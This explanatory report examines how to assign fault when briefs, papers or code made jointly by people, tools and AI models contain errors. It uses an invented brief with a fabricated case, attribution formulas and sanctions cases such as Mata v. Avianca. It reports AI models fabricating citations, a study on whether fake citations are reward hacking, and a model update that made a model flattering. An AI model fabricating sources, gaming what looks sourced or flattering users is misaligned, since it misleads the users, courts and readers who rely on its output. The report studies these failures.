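# Assigning fault for errors made jointly by people, tools and AI models

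## What has to be decided when an error has several makers

Court briefs, research papers and software changes increasingly come from a chain of people, conventional software and AI models. In this report, the artifact is the finished product and the pipeline is the chain that produced it. When an artifact contains an error, someone, such as a judge, journal editor or engineering manager, has to decide which person, tool or model caused it, which should have caught it, and who has to answer for it. The same problem arose in groups of people long before AI. AI models make it harder because they can write convincing falsehoods that no person intended, and people later in the pipeline may pass them along unread.

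The following example is invented. A law firm is preparing a brief in a dispute over a late delivery.

1. An associate, a junior lawyer at the firm, asks a chatbot for a paragraph of legal argument. The chatbot drafts one that cites a case that does not exist.
2. The associate pastes the paragraph into the brief.
3. The firm's written procedure tells the associate to look up every citation before passing the brief on. The associate is short of time and skips the check.
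4. A partner, the senior lawyer in charge, signs the brief without reading it, and the firm files it.

The other side's lawyers search for the case, fail to find it and tell the judge. Whose fault is it?

### Four questions inside the word "fault"

The judge might want to know where the error originated, meaning the step at which it first entered the artifact, here the brief. That is step 1, the chatbot's draft, assuming the draft paragraph already belongs to the brief. Someone who thinks the brief only begins in the firm's word processor would put the origin at the pasting. The associate and the chatbot's maker would both care a good deal about this difference. A causal test doesn't settle the matter by itself, since the false citation would have stayed out of court if any one of the four steps had gone differently.

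A missed check is a later step whose job was to catch the error and which did not. The associate's skipped lookup is clearly one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write software, argues that a checker who was not assigned to check something should not inherit responsibility just because it could have caught the mistake. By that standard, the judge's clerk did not miss a check. In practice, clerks often have to do the work anyway. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points out that when filers do not verify their citations, the task shifts to opposing lawyers, clerks and judges, who are badly placed to do it. The partner is a harder case. If signing the brief includes reading it, there were two missed checks, and courts do expect lawyers to verify what they file.

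Who must answer for the error is a separate question. The answerable party is the person or organisation that must explain, repair or pay for the error, even without having caused it. Here that is most obviously the partner, who signed the brief, and perhaps the firm as well. The chatbot cannot be answerable, because it cannot pay a fine or lose a licence.

The last question is what should change, and the answer may lie outside the four steps. The easiest fix may be a program that automatically looks up every citation and blocks the filing of any brief with an unmatched one. The example can therefore give four different answers: the chatbot introduced the error, the associate missed the check, the partner answers for it, and the firm's filing software should change.

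Philosophers of law drew much of this distinction well before chatbots. Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* recounts the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's story of a drunken sea captain who loses a ship, which Hart used to distinguish four senses of "responsible". Role responsibility covers the duties of a post. Causal responsibility belongs to whatever brought about the loss, which can be a storm as well as a captain. Liability responsibility determines who must pay or give an account. Capacity responsibility is a person's ability to understand and control their own conduct. As Johnson notes, liability can fall on a company that did everything possible to make its product safe. Blame usually also requires the capacity, a failure to do what one was supposed to do, and a causal link from that failure to the harm. The associate meets all three conditions. The chatbot meets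 the causal one, and the judge can deal with the brief without settling the dispute over whether it could ever meet the others.

Some research on AI agents deliberately uses one label for both the origin of an error and the failure to catch it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and marked the earliest point in each at which failure became inevitable. An early mistake does not count as that point while a later component is still responsible for correcting it. If one component invents a fact and an assigned verifier lets it through two steps later, the paper attributes the failure to the verifier.

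Under this rule, the chatbot gets none of the fault for the brief. Whether the fault goes to the associate or the partner depends on the partner's role. If the partner was supposed to read the brief, failure became inevitable only at the signature, so the fault is the partner's. If signing was a formality, the fault stays with the associate for skipping the lookup. The rule is sensible for engineers who want to know which component to repair first, but it would be a poor basis for telling the chatbot's maker that nothing went wrong in the draft.

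Even when the questions are separated, more than one person may be the answer to each. The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, poor testing, bad interface design, overconfidence and weak follow-up of accident reports among the causes, and any one of these might not have killed anyone without the rest. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. One operator had learned to ignore the machine's cryptic error messages because most of them had nothing to do with patient safety. It is hard to say whether she missed a check, because she was the person at the console, but the designers had built a warning system that led its users to ignore it.

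### Why a model writes a citation to nothing

A fabricated citation is a reference to a case or paper that does not exist, or a quotation that its source does not contain. Citing a real case that does not support the point is a different error, and often harder to spot. Lawyers occasionally filed made-up citations before AI, but we need to explain why a language model produces them so fluently.

A language model learns from a huge body of text which strings of words are probable, and it writes by producing probable strings. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this with an easier-looking task, which is to say whether a given statement is valid. Any model that writes can also do this task, if one counts as "valid" every string to which the model assigns more than a certain probability. That gives a lower bound on how often it must write something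 false:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the rate of false output, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is the error rate on the "is it valid?" task, measured on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which tends to be small after the first stage of training. When plausible errors also vastly outnumber valid statements, the last two terms are close to zero, and a model that cannot distinguish valid statements from errors must produce false output at a substantial rate.

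Models learn spelling well because it follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates. Case citations pose a similar problem. "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 of volume 995 of a particular series of law reports. A model can easily learn this format, but which case starts on that page is close to arbitrary.

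Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most tests give a point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher on average.

How the user words the request matters too. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve versions of openly available models and changed only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in models that had been through the later training but not in the raw ones, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. A control prompt that asked only for a longer answer did not account for the increase. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Naboulsi leaves the cause open. Training may have rewarded answers that look sourced, or the models may just be following the instruction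 to cite. In either case, if the associate in the example of the invented brief typed "with citations", the error still originated at step 1, but the associate's request helped to produce it.

### Lookup tools, and models with tools attached

A search or lookup tool works differently. The Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* compares a citation with a database of about 18 million and returns the record if there is a match. It cannot make up a case, so for "1 U.S. 200", which does not exist, it returns a "not found" code.

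The lookup service can still mislead a careless user. "Not found" means only that the case is absent from this database. The service looks up at most 250 citations per request and marks the rest as not looked up, which someone in a hurry could take for a pass. A match doesn't prove much by itself either. One citation in the tests by Liu and colleagues paired the name "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" with 995 F.2d 348, so a lookup by number alone would have matched it to a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

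Many products now combine the two. In May 2026 the same organisation connected its case-law database to Anthropic's chatbot. O'Diah (2026), in *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*, says the connection makes legal answers meaningfully more reliable but that human judgment remains essential. Both claims seem right. A connected model can look up a case, but the connection does not force it to, and the model still writes the sentence that reports the result.

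The evidence on combining models with tools is mixed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten systems from 2025, most of them models with web search, and found that 3 to 13% of the web addresses these systems cited had probably never existed. When three newer models also had a link-checking tool, dead links fell below 1%. But a smaller model with the same tool kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

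The problem remains even when models choose from a closed list of real cases. In Demir (2026), *Commit or Abstain?*, models had to pick which holding (a court's ruling on a point of law) a passage was citing, with "none of these" among the options. When the right holding was missing, six text-generating models still chose a wrong one in 38 to 86% of items. The most cautious of four specialised models, which return probabilities instead of text, did so in 30%, but it also declined to answer in 26% of the items where the right holding was listed.

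"The AI tool made it up" is too coarse a description for assigning fault, because the search may have failed, the model may have ignored a good result, or the code that passes text between the two may have cut something off. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a customer-service system that normally consults a customer's order history but gives generic advice whenever a usage limit blocks the lookup. The customer sees poor advice from the AI, but the problem began when the lookup was blocked.

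### Acting under someone else's name

An agent is an AI model that writes text and also uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. It needs permission to take these actions, and the quickest way to give it is to let the agent use a person's account. The agent can then open and submit anything that person can.

Suppose the associate in the example had instead used an agent, running under the associate's login, to draft the paragraph, put it into the brief and upload the brief to the firm's filing system. According to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), every later log of such actions looks exactly as if the person had performed them. Steps 1 and 2 would then both appear as the associate's work. The login may be a good reason to make the associate answer for the result, but it is poor evidence of what the associate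 did.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats this as an old security problem that agents make worse. Its *Back to the Future* recommends giving each agent its own identity, bound to the identity of the person or system operating it. In an earlier NIST draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to handle authority that an agent exercises "on behalf of" someone, and how to tie the agent's actions back to a human's approval.

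NIST warns that people start clicking "allow" by reflex when their agents ask for permission too often. The record then shows that a human approved the action but not whether they considered it, much as a partner's signature on the brief doesn't show whether the partner checked it.

### What each kind of evidence can offer

Court orders and postmortems (an organisation's own written account of an incident) give the most detail about a single pipeline. A judge can demand an explanation, which can reveal facts that nobody could learn from the brief alone. In several cases that Liu and colleagues collected, lawyers said they had not checked because they lacked time. But an order exists only because somebody noticed the error and a judge thought it worth writing about, so orders are poor evidence of how often similar errors go uncaught.

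Postmortems are also limited because organisations write them about themselves. Even an honest one can be inconclusive. After an April 2025 update made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering, the company suggested in a published account that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. Public incident databases tend to be less detailed because, as Ezell and colleagues observe, they rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning.

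Counts of errors cover far more cases. One public tracker that Demir cites listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. For research papers, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) uses the rate of unmatchable references from before language models as a baseline for ordinary mistakes and attributes the later excess to AI. This is a sensible way to account for the references that people get wrong themselves. However, it produces an estimate for a whole population of papers, and cannot show whether a model invented a particular bad reference or whether a co-author was supposed to check it.

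Experiments can isolate the model's part in an error by keeping the prompts the same. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting prompts, so differences in fabrication reflect the models and not the lawyers using them. The early models fabricated about 25% of citations, the best one from mid-2024 fabricated 1.23%, and GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57% in late 2025. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports a similar test for academic writing, with rates from 11.4% to 56.8% across ten models. These tests include no associate or partner, so their rates probably overstate what reaches a finished document, since people catch some of the errors first.

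Other experiments study how observers assign responsibility. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about harms involving a person and an AI system. They assigned more causal responsibility to the AI when it had chosen the means, and more to the human when the human had set both the goal and the means. These results can help predict how a jury or a manager will react to the brief, but they don't show whether that reaction is correct.

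## Tests for choosing the responsible step

A but-for cause is a step without which the error would not have reached the final artifact. Courts usually begin by asking whether a step meets this definition. In the invented brief, the chatbot's fabrication of the citation, the pasting of it into the brief and both failed checks are all but-for causes, because correcting any one of them would have kept the false citation out of court.

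The answers about the checks depend on what counts as a check. A partner who read the whole brief but looked nothing up might still have signed it, because an invented citation looks just like a real one. From here on, "check" means a lookup that would have shown that the case was missing.

### Why causation does not pick a culprit

Suppose that at this firm the chatbot invents a case in 10% of briefs, associates miss 30% of the invented cases, and partners miss 50% of the ones that get past the associates. The share of briefs that go to court with an invented case is then

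$$0.10 \times 0.30 \times 0.50 = 0.015$$

or 15 briefs in a thousand. Halve any one of the three rates and the result falls to 7.5 in a thousand. A better model, more careful associates and more careful partners would all do the same amount of good, so the arithmetic gives no reason to single out one of them. (The partners' 50% may itself depend on the associates. Partners who trust their associates probably check less than they would if they worked alone.)

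The but-for test can also leave no one responsible. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, use the standard legal example of two campers who each carelessly let a fire escape. The fires merge and burn down a lodge, which either fire would have destroyed alone. Neither camper is a but-for cause, since the lodge would have burned anyway. Suppose the brief contains two invented cases, one from the chatbot and one that the associate misremembered, and the judge would have thrown it out for either. Neither invention is then a but-for cause of the judge's decision.

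Few people would accept that result, and the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, treats both fires as causes. Legal scholars have proposed a broader test called NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". It counts something as a cause if it belongs to a set of factors that was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without it. Ferey and Dehez illustrate it with three people who lean on a parked car and send it down a mountain, when any two of them could have done so. No one person was necessary, but each belongs to a pair that could move the car only together, so all three are causes. The NESS test handles both examples well, but it makes the list of causes longer, so it doesn't help someone who wants to identify a single responsible party.

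The answer also depends on how someone describes the situation. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, discusses a forest fire that follows a lightning strike and a dropped match. If either could have started the fire alone, neither is a but-for cause, but if the wood was so wet that the fire needed both, each is a but-for cause. Halpern thinks there is not necessarily a "right" causal model and regards this as an advantage, because people can then argue about which model fits the world better. At the law firm, they would probably argue about whether the model should include the partner's check. If partners there never check citations, someone could leave that check out, and then the partner's failure to check could not be a cause.

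### The earliest repair and the point of no return

Engineers who build AI agents usually want to name a single component and step responsible for a failed run, because they have to decide what to repair first. They call this task failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave a definition that several later papers have adopted.

Take a failed run τ, and write Z = 1 for failure and Z = 0 for success. Choose a step t, at which component i made a mistake, and replace its action with a correct one. Everything before t stays the same, and the later actions adjust to the correction. Call the new run τ<sup>(i,t)</sup>. If it succeeds, the mistake was a decisive error:

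$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{if } Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

A run may contain several decisive errors, and in that case Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\,\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1} t$$

Correcting the chatbot's draft, doing the lookup, or checking before signing would each have saved the brief. The draft came first, so the chatbot's invention is the responsible step.

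Choosing the earliest step is a convention. *ReCast* (2026) follows it but notes that the steps it passes over may also contain errors. *HPFA* (2026) justifies the convention on the grounds that later steps that could also have been repaired are consequences of the first one. That reasoning fits a model that gets a sum wrong and carries the wrong total forward. It fits the associate poorly, because he or she skipped the lookup for lack of time and would have skipped it even if every citation had been real.

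The tests also differ in how "the later actions adjust". Zhang and colleagues adjust them "to ensure correctness", while under *HPFA* the system reruns them and accepts the result, right or wrong. In the brief with two invented cases, suppose the associate adds the misremembered one after the chatbot has finished. Read literally, Zhang and colleagues' rule corrects the associate's case along with everything else after the draft, so the draft is still a decisive error. If the associate instead did the work again, they might well misremember the case in the same way, and then correcting the draft would not fix the brief.

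Some of these definitions were not meant to cover people. *ReCast* considers only the actions of models as candidates for the responsible step, which makes sense for a system made up of agents. Someone who used the method at a law firm would rule out the associate and the partner before examining anything they did.

Other researchers keep the repair test but break ties differently when several repairs would work. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) applies preset "responsibility-boundary principles" to separate the step that introduced an error from steps that only carried it out, passed it on or exposed it. These include rules for deciding between the source of a bad plan and the component that executed it. *DeFA* (2026) compares how directly each candidate step explains the failure. In its worked example,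 a failure runs from step 12 through step 16 to step 19, and the method selects step 16, as the benchmark's human annotators did.

Chen and colleagues, whose benchmark came up earlier, look for the point of no return instead. In their notation Ω = 0 means failure, 𝒯<sub>≤t</sub> is the run up to and including step t, and 𝒞 is the set of all the ways in which the run could feasibly continue from there. The responsible step is the earliest one after which every continuation fails:

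$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \forall\, \mathcal{T}' \in \mathcal{C}(\mathcal{T}_{\le t}),\ \Omega(\mathcal{T}_{\le t} \oplus \mathcal{T}') = 0\,\}$$

For the invented brief, that is the partner's signature, provided that checking was part of the partner's job.

The proviso about duty comes from Chen and colleagues' explanation of their rule. The formula itself covers only whether recovery is possible, and the two criteria can give different results. The brief is recoverable whether the partner catches half of all invented cases or one in a hundred, because a single successful continuation is enough. If the partner's catch rate drops from one in a hundred to zero, all of the fault moves back to the associate, although almost nothing has changed in practice.

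The two definitions also give different results when a checker is added. If the firm hires a proofreader to check briefs after the partner has signed them, and the proofreader also misses the case, Chen and colleagues' rule moves the fault from the partner to the proofreader. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, it stays with the chatbot however many people fail to check. Zhang and colleagues' rule is therefore more useful for improving the model, and Chen and colleagues' for improving the checking. Neither seems to me a good way to decide who should be punished. Automated methods also name the labelled step in only a minority of runs on either benchmark.

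### Dividing the responsibility

Another approach is to give everyone a number. In 2004, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, defined a degree of responsibility:

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each winning vote already matters, so its degree is 1, as it is for every but-for cause. The chatbot's invention, the associate's skipped lookup and the partner's unchecked signature therefore get 1 each. The two invented cases get 1/2 each, because either was enough to make the brief fail, and one would have to be removed before the other mattered.

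These numbers are not shares, since the three failures add up to 3. To divide a fine, we need something like the Shapley value, which comes from the branch of game theory that deals with splitting joint gains and costs. Line up the contributors in every possible order, add them one at a time, and note whose arrival brings about the harm. A contributor's share is the fraction of orders in which that happens. As a formula, with n contributors, s the size of group S, and v(S) the harm that group S would have caused by itself:

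$$SV_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(n-s)!\,(s-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})\bigr]$$

When all three failures are necessary, the harm occurs only when the last one is added. Each is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3 of the fault. When either of two errors is enough, the harm occurs as soon as the first is added, and each gets 1/2.

| How the harm came about | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
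|---|---|---|
| A model invents a case and two checks fail, all three being necessary | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| A brief contains two invented cases, either enough to sink it | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| A program contains three slips, any two enough to crash it | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| A model invents a reference and two co-authors each paste it into a paper, either paste being enough | model 1, co-authors 1/2 each | model 2/3, co-authors 1/6 each |

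The program with three slips has the same structure as the parked car. The paper matches another of Ferey and Dehez's cases, in which three firms poison a fish pond and the largest polluter needs the help of either of the others to kill the fish. The but-for test would clear both co-authors, because removing either one's paste alone would not have prevented the error. The Shapley value gives each of them a small share of the fault, which seems closer to right.

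The case for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies three axioms, which Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) list in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*. The shares must add up to the blame of the whole group. Swapping people's names must not change their shares. And if someone adds at least as much to the blame of every possible group in one situation as in another, their share in the first situation must be at least as large as in the second. Not everyone accepts the first axiom. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher D. E. Cooper, who compared some collective wrongs to a stew, whose flavour nobody can divide among its ingredients.

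A more practical difficulty is deciding who or what counts as a contributor. If the contributors are the chatbot, the associate and the partner, the associate gets 1/3 of the blame. If they are the four steps, each gets 1/4, and the associate bears half for performing two of them, the pasting and the skipped lookup. If the chatbot counts only as the associate's tool, the associate and the partner get half each. Adding a careless proofreader at the end would reduce the associate's share from 1/3 to 1/4, although the associate did nothing differently. The degree of responsibility stays at 1 in that case, which is an advantage of that measure.

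Both kinds of number are useful in law. Under joint and several liability, as Friedenberg and Halpern describe it, an injured party can recover the full amount from any one of the wrongdoers, who can then try to get some of it back from the others. Each wrongdoer is therefore liable to the injured party as if assigned a 1. The wrongdoers still need shares to divide the amount among themselves, and Ferey and Dehez propose the Shapley value as a benchmark for this. Since the chatbot cannot pay its third, the people would have to cover it themselves or persuade a court that the chatbot's maker should.

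A split into equal thirds also doesn't account for how badly each person behaved. A companion article, *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016), argues that a weighted Shapley value matches the Restatement's procedure, which apportions damages first by causation and then by responsibility. The weights must come from outside the causal analysis.

### Duty, foresight and cost

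The most obvious reason to hold a step responsible is that someone had been assigned to do it. Here the firm had told the associate to do the lookup, so this test points to the associate. But whoever writes the procedure can decide in advance who will take the blame. A chatbot's maker, for example, can write terms of use that tell every user to verify everything. Such a term is good evidence that users were warned, but it doesn't show that the maker did what it reasonably could to make the chatbot invent less.

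Foreseeability is about what a person knew, or should have known, before acting. Chockler and Halpern build it into a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is a person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations that the person thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

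We can use the made-up rates to calculate the associate's degree of blame in the same way. Before skipping the lookup, an associate who knows the rates should expect a 10% chance of an invented case and a 50% chance that the partner will miss it. The degree of blame is 0.10 × 0.50, or 0.05. For a partner about to sign without checking, it is 0.10 × 0.30, or 0.03, because the associates have already caught most of the invented cases. An associate who believed that chatbots never invent cases would get 0.

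That last figure seems too low. Chockler and Halpern address this problem with the example of a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if judged by what the doctor believed. But a lawyer might argue that the doctor should have known, because the danger is well documented, and by that standard the degree of blame is high. Similarly, an associate in 2026 would have trouble claiming that nobody could have known about AI hallucinations, because so many court matters about them are already on record.

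The cost of prevention matters as well. Friedenberg and Halpern start from an earlier formula for one person's blame, which multiplies the extra risk that the person created, δ, by a factor that shrinks as the better action becomes more expensive:

$$\delta \times \frac{N - c}{N}$$

Here c is the extra cost of the better action, and N is a number larger than any of the costs, which sets how much cost should matter. In one example, a committee of seven votes down a bill that all of them wanted to pass. Two members have the same beliefs, but changing their vote would have cost one 2,000 units and the other 500. Their degrees of blame are about 0.073 and 0.120 respectively. By this reasoning, an associate who skipped a two-minute lookup deserves more blame than one whom the firm had given two hundred citations to check in an hour.

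The legal scholar Guido Calabresi went further in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He saw a good case for placing the cost of an accident on the cheapest cost avoider, the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost, even if that party did nothing blameworthy. The aim is to have fewer accidents at a reasonable price. This principle fits the multiplication at the start of the section well. Halving any of the three rates prevents the same number of bad filings, so it makes sense to halve whichever rate costs least to halve.

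The cheapest cost avoider depends on how many briefs we consider. For this one brief, it was almost certainly the associate, who could have checked the citations in a few minutes. For a thousand briefs, a program that looks up every citation would probably be cheaper than a thousand reminders to associates, which would make the firm the cheapest cost avoider. For all the firms that use the same chatbot, it could be the chatbot's maker, who can spread the cost of one improvement over every customer. A judge who has only one brief to consider will tend to look only at the associate and the partner.

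In the invented example, duty, foresight and cost all give good reasons to assign fault for the missed lookup to the associate. If the firm had allowed too little time to do the lookup, the duty would still be the associate's, but foresight and cost would be reasons to fault the firm, which could have foreseen the result and prevented it at lower cost.

### When nobody seems to fit

All of this assumes that somebody can fairly bear the fault. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that with machines that learn, sometimes nobody can. It starts from the premise that we can fairly hold people responsible only if they have control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the maker to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. For example, you are responsible if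 you burn down your house while using a candle properly, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which badly harms a business deal. The maker could not have predicted this, and no operator chose it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, an option Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

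The associate had no more control over the chatbot's wording than the executive had over the elevator, but the associate did control whether anyone looked up the case. Matthias considers making a human checker responsible in a footnote about a system that diagnoses lung cancer. A human expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the system was designed for places that have no such expert. A law firm has many lawyers who could check a case. The responsibility gap is harder to dismiss for an agent that drafts and files hundreds of documents overnight, because checking them all might cost more than the agent saves. Even then, somebody decided to run the agent without checks and might be responsible for that decision. Matthias similarly allows that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

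Several philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that AI does not necessarily create one, and it distinguishes cases in which nobody is responsible from cases in which it is hard to tell who is responsible for what. Its example of the second kind is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had not fitted a warning light. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out how responsible each one was. The chapter also holds that developers of unpredictable technology have a stronger duty to think ahead about what could go wrong.

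Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, similarly argues that the supposed gap reduces to the problem of many hands and to questions about how groups act. Kiener (2025) accepts that AI makes responsibility difficult but, contrary to Matthias, argues that many people are responsible for the harm. For briefs, papers and software changes, Kiener's description seems better. The but-for test produced too many candidates for the brief, and a person usually decides whether to release such work, however little control anyone had over the model's words.

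*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* defends a narrower gap, in responsibility for statements. A person who tells you something normally answers to you for its truth. The paper argues that treating a chatbot as someone's proxy doesn't identify a person who answers for its statements, and that the usual replies to Matthias don't work for chatbots. Responsibility then seems to belong to the chatbot itself, which leaves an awkward choice between denying that chatbots really say anything and broadening our idea of responsibility. In the example, this gap could exist only between the chatbot and the associate. By the time the judge reads the brief, the partner has signed it, and the judge can ask the partner to answer for its contents.

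## Court sanctions for fabricated citations

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which applies to civil cases in US federal trial courts, a lawyer who signs or files a brief or other paper, or later argues from it, certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief, formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

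The signer therefore promises to have checked the filing, but does not guarantee that it is correct. A lawyer who reads a case carefully but misunderstands it has probably followed the rule, while one who files a chatbot's text without checking it has not. Rovini (2026), in *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, calls a lawyer's duties of competence, supervision and candour "nondelegable", so a lawyer cannot hand them to a tool. This settles a point that the causal tests left open for the invented brief. Even if partners at that firm never check citations, a partner who signs the brief takes on the duty to check them.

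Rule 11 also affects what judges investigate. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) explains how the rule applies in the federal courts in New York. If the opposing side asks for sanctions, the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw the filing. After that, the court need only find that the lawyer acted unreasonably. A judge who raises the matter unprompted has to find bad faith, which can mean that the lawyer knew the truth or deliberately avoided learning it. That judge has to ask what the lawyer knew and when, and the best evidence is often what the lawyer did after someone questioned the citations.

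A penalty under the rule may go no further than deterrence requires, so its size is a poor measure of how much of the error a lawyer caused.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

Castel was the judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart. His lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief opposing the airline's motion to dismiss. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the brief. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases it cited.

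Schwartz later gave the court his chat history. He first asked ChatGPT to argue a position, and the response cited no cases. When he then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, ChatGPT made them up. This fits Naboulsi's finding that asking for citations increases fabrication.

In March 2023 Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. In April the judge ordered copies of the cases. Schwartz compiled excerpts that ChatGPT had generated, and LoDuca swore to an affidavit presenting them, though he had never seen a draft of it. One of the fabricated decisions, *Varghese*, began as a claim over a man's death and then became a complaint from a passenger turned away from an overbooked flight. Schwartz did not admit where the cases had come from until 25 May.

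Castel judged the two lawyers separately, because under Rule 11 a court may not treat one lawyer's knowledge as another's. He found that LoDuca's signing the brief without making any inquiry was bad faith in itself. LoDuca had also falsely told the court that he was on vacation, to get more time for Schwartz, who was the one away. Castel based his finding against Schwartz on what Schwartz did later. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it and said nothing. He also told the court that ChatGPT had been a "supplement" to his research, when it was the only source of his substantive arguments.

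Castel wrote that poor and sloppy research would merely have been unreasonable. He added that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's brief or the April orders. He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 in total, with each liable for the full amount, and to send letters to Mata and to every real judge whom the fake opinions named as an author.

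### Two firms, and a check that neither made

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented a policyholder in a dispute with an insurer. The order, on file with the US District Court for the Central District of California (2025), includes sworn statements from the lawyers. A senior lawyer at Ellis George, who was busy preparing for another trial, used three AI products (CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google's Gemini) to produce an outline. He emailed it to K&L Gates without mentioning AI, and the lawyers there incorporated it into the brief. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

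Each firm thought someone else was checking the citations. A K&L Gates partner said he had presumed Ellis George would check them when it finalised the brief, and the Ellis George lawyer said he had assumed somebody had already done so. K&L Gates blocked its own lawyers from using AI tools without training, but this did not stop AI research from reaching them by email from another firm.

Michael Wilner, a retired judge and the court-appointed special master for part of the case, could not find two of the citations in the brief and emailed the lawyers. About two hours later they filed a revised brief. It omitted those two citations but still contained about half a dozen other AI errors, and the covering email described the two citations as "inadvertently included". Wilner considered this perhaps the worst part of the affair.

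He found that the lawyers had collectively acted in a way "tantamount to bad faith", threw out their briefs and denied them the documents they had sought. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, made up of $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards the other side's costs. Each firm was liable for the whole sum. He called the episode "a collective debacle" and did not penalise any individual lawyer.

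The lawyer who wrote the outline said he was unsure whether one of the three tools had returned false information or he had copied something down wrongly. Wilner did not need to work out the origin of each error, because the order would have made sense either way.

### Drafters, signers and local counsel

Many federal cases have a lead lawyer from another state, whom the court admits for that case only, and a local lawyer who knows the court and often signs or files the papers. Their relationship is similar to that of the associate and the partner in the invented example, except that they may work for different firms and hardly know each other.

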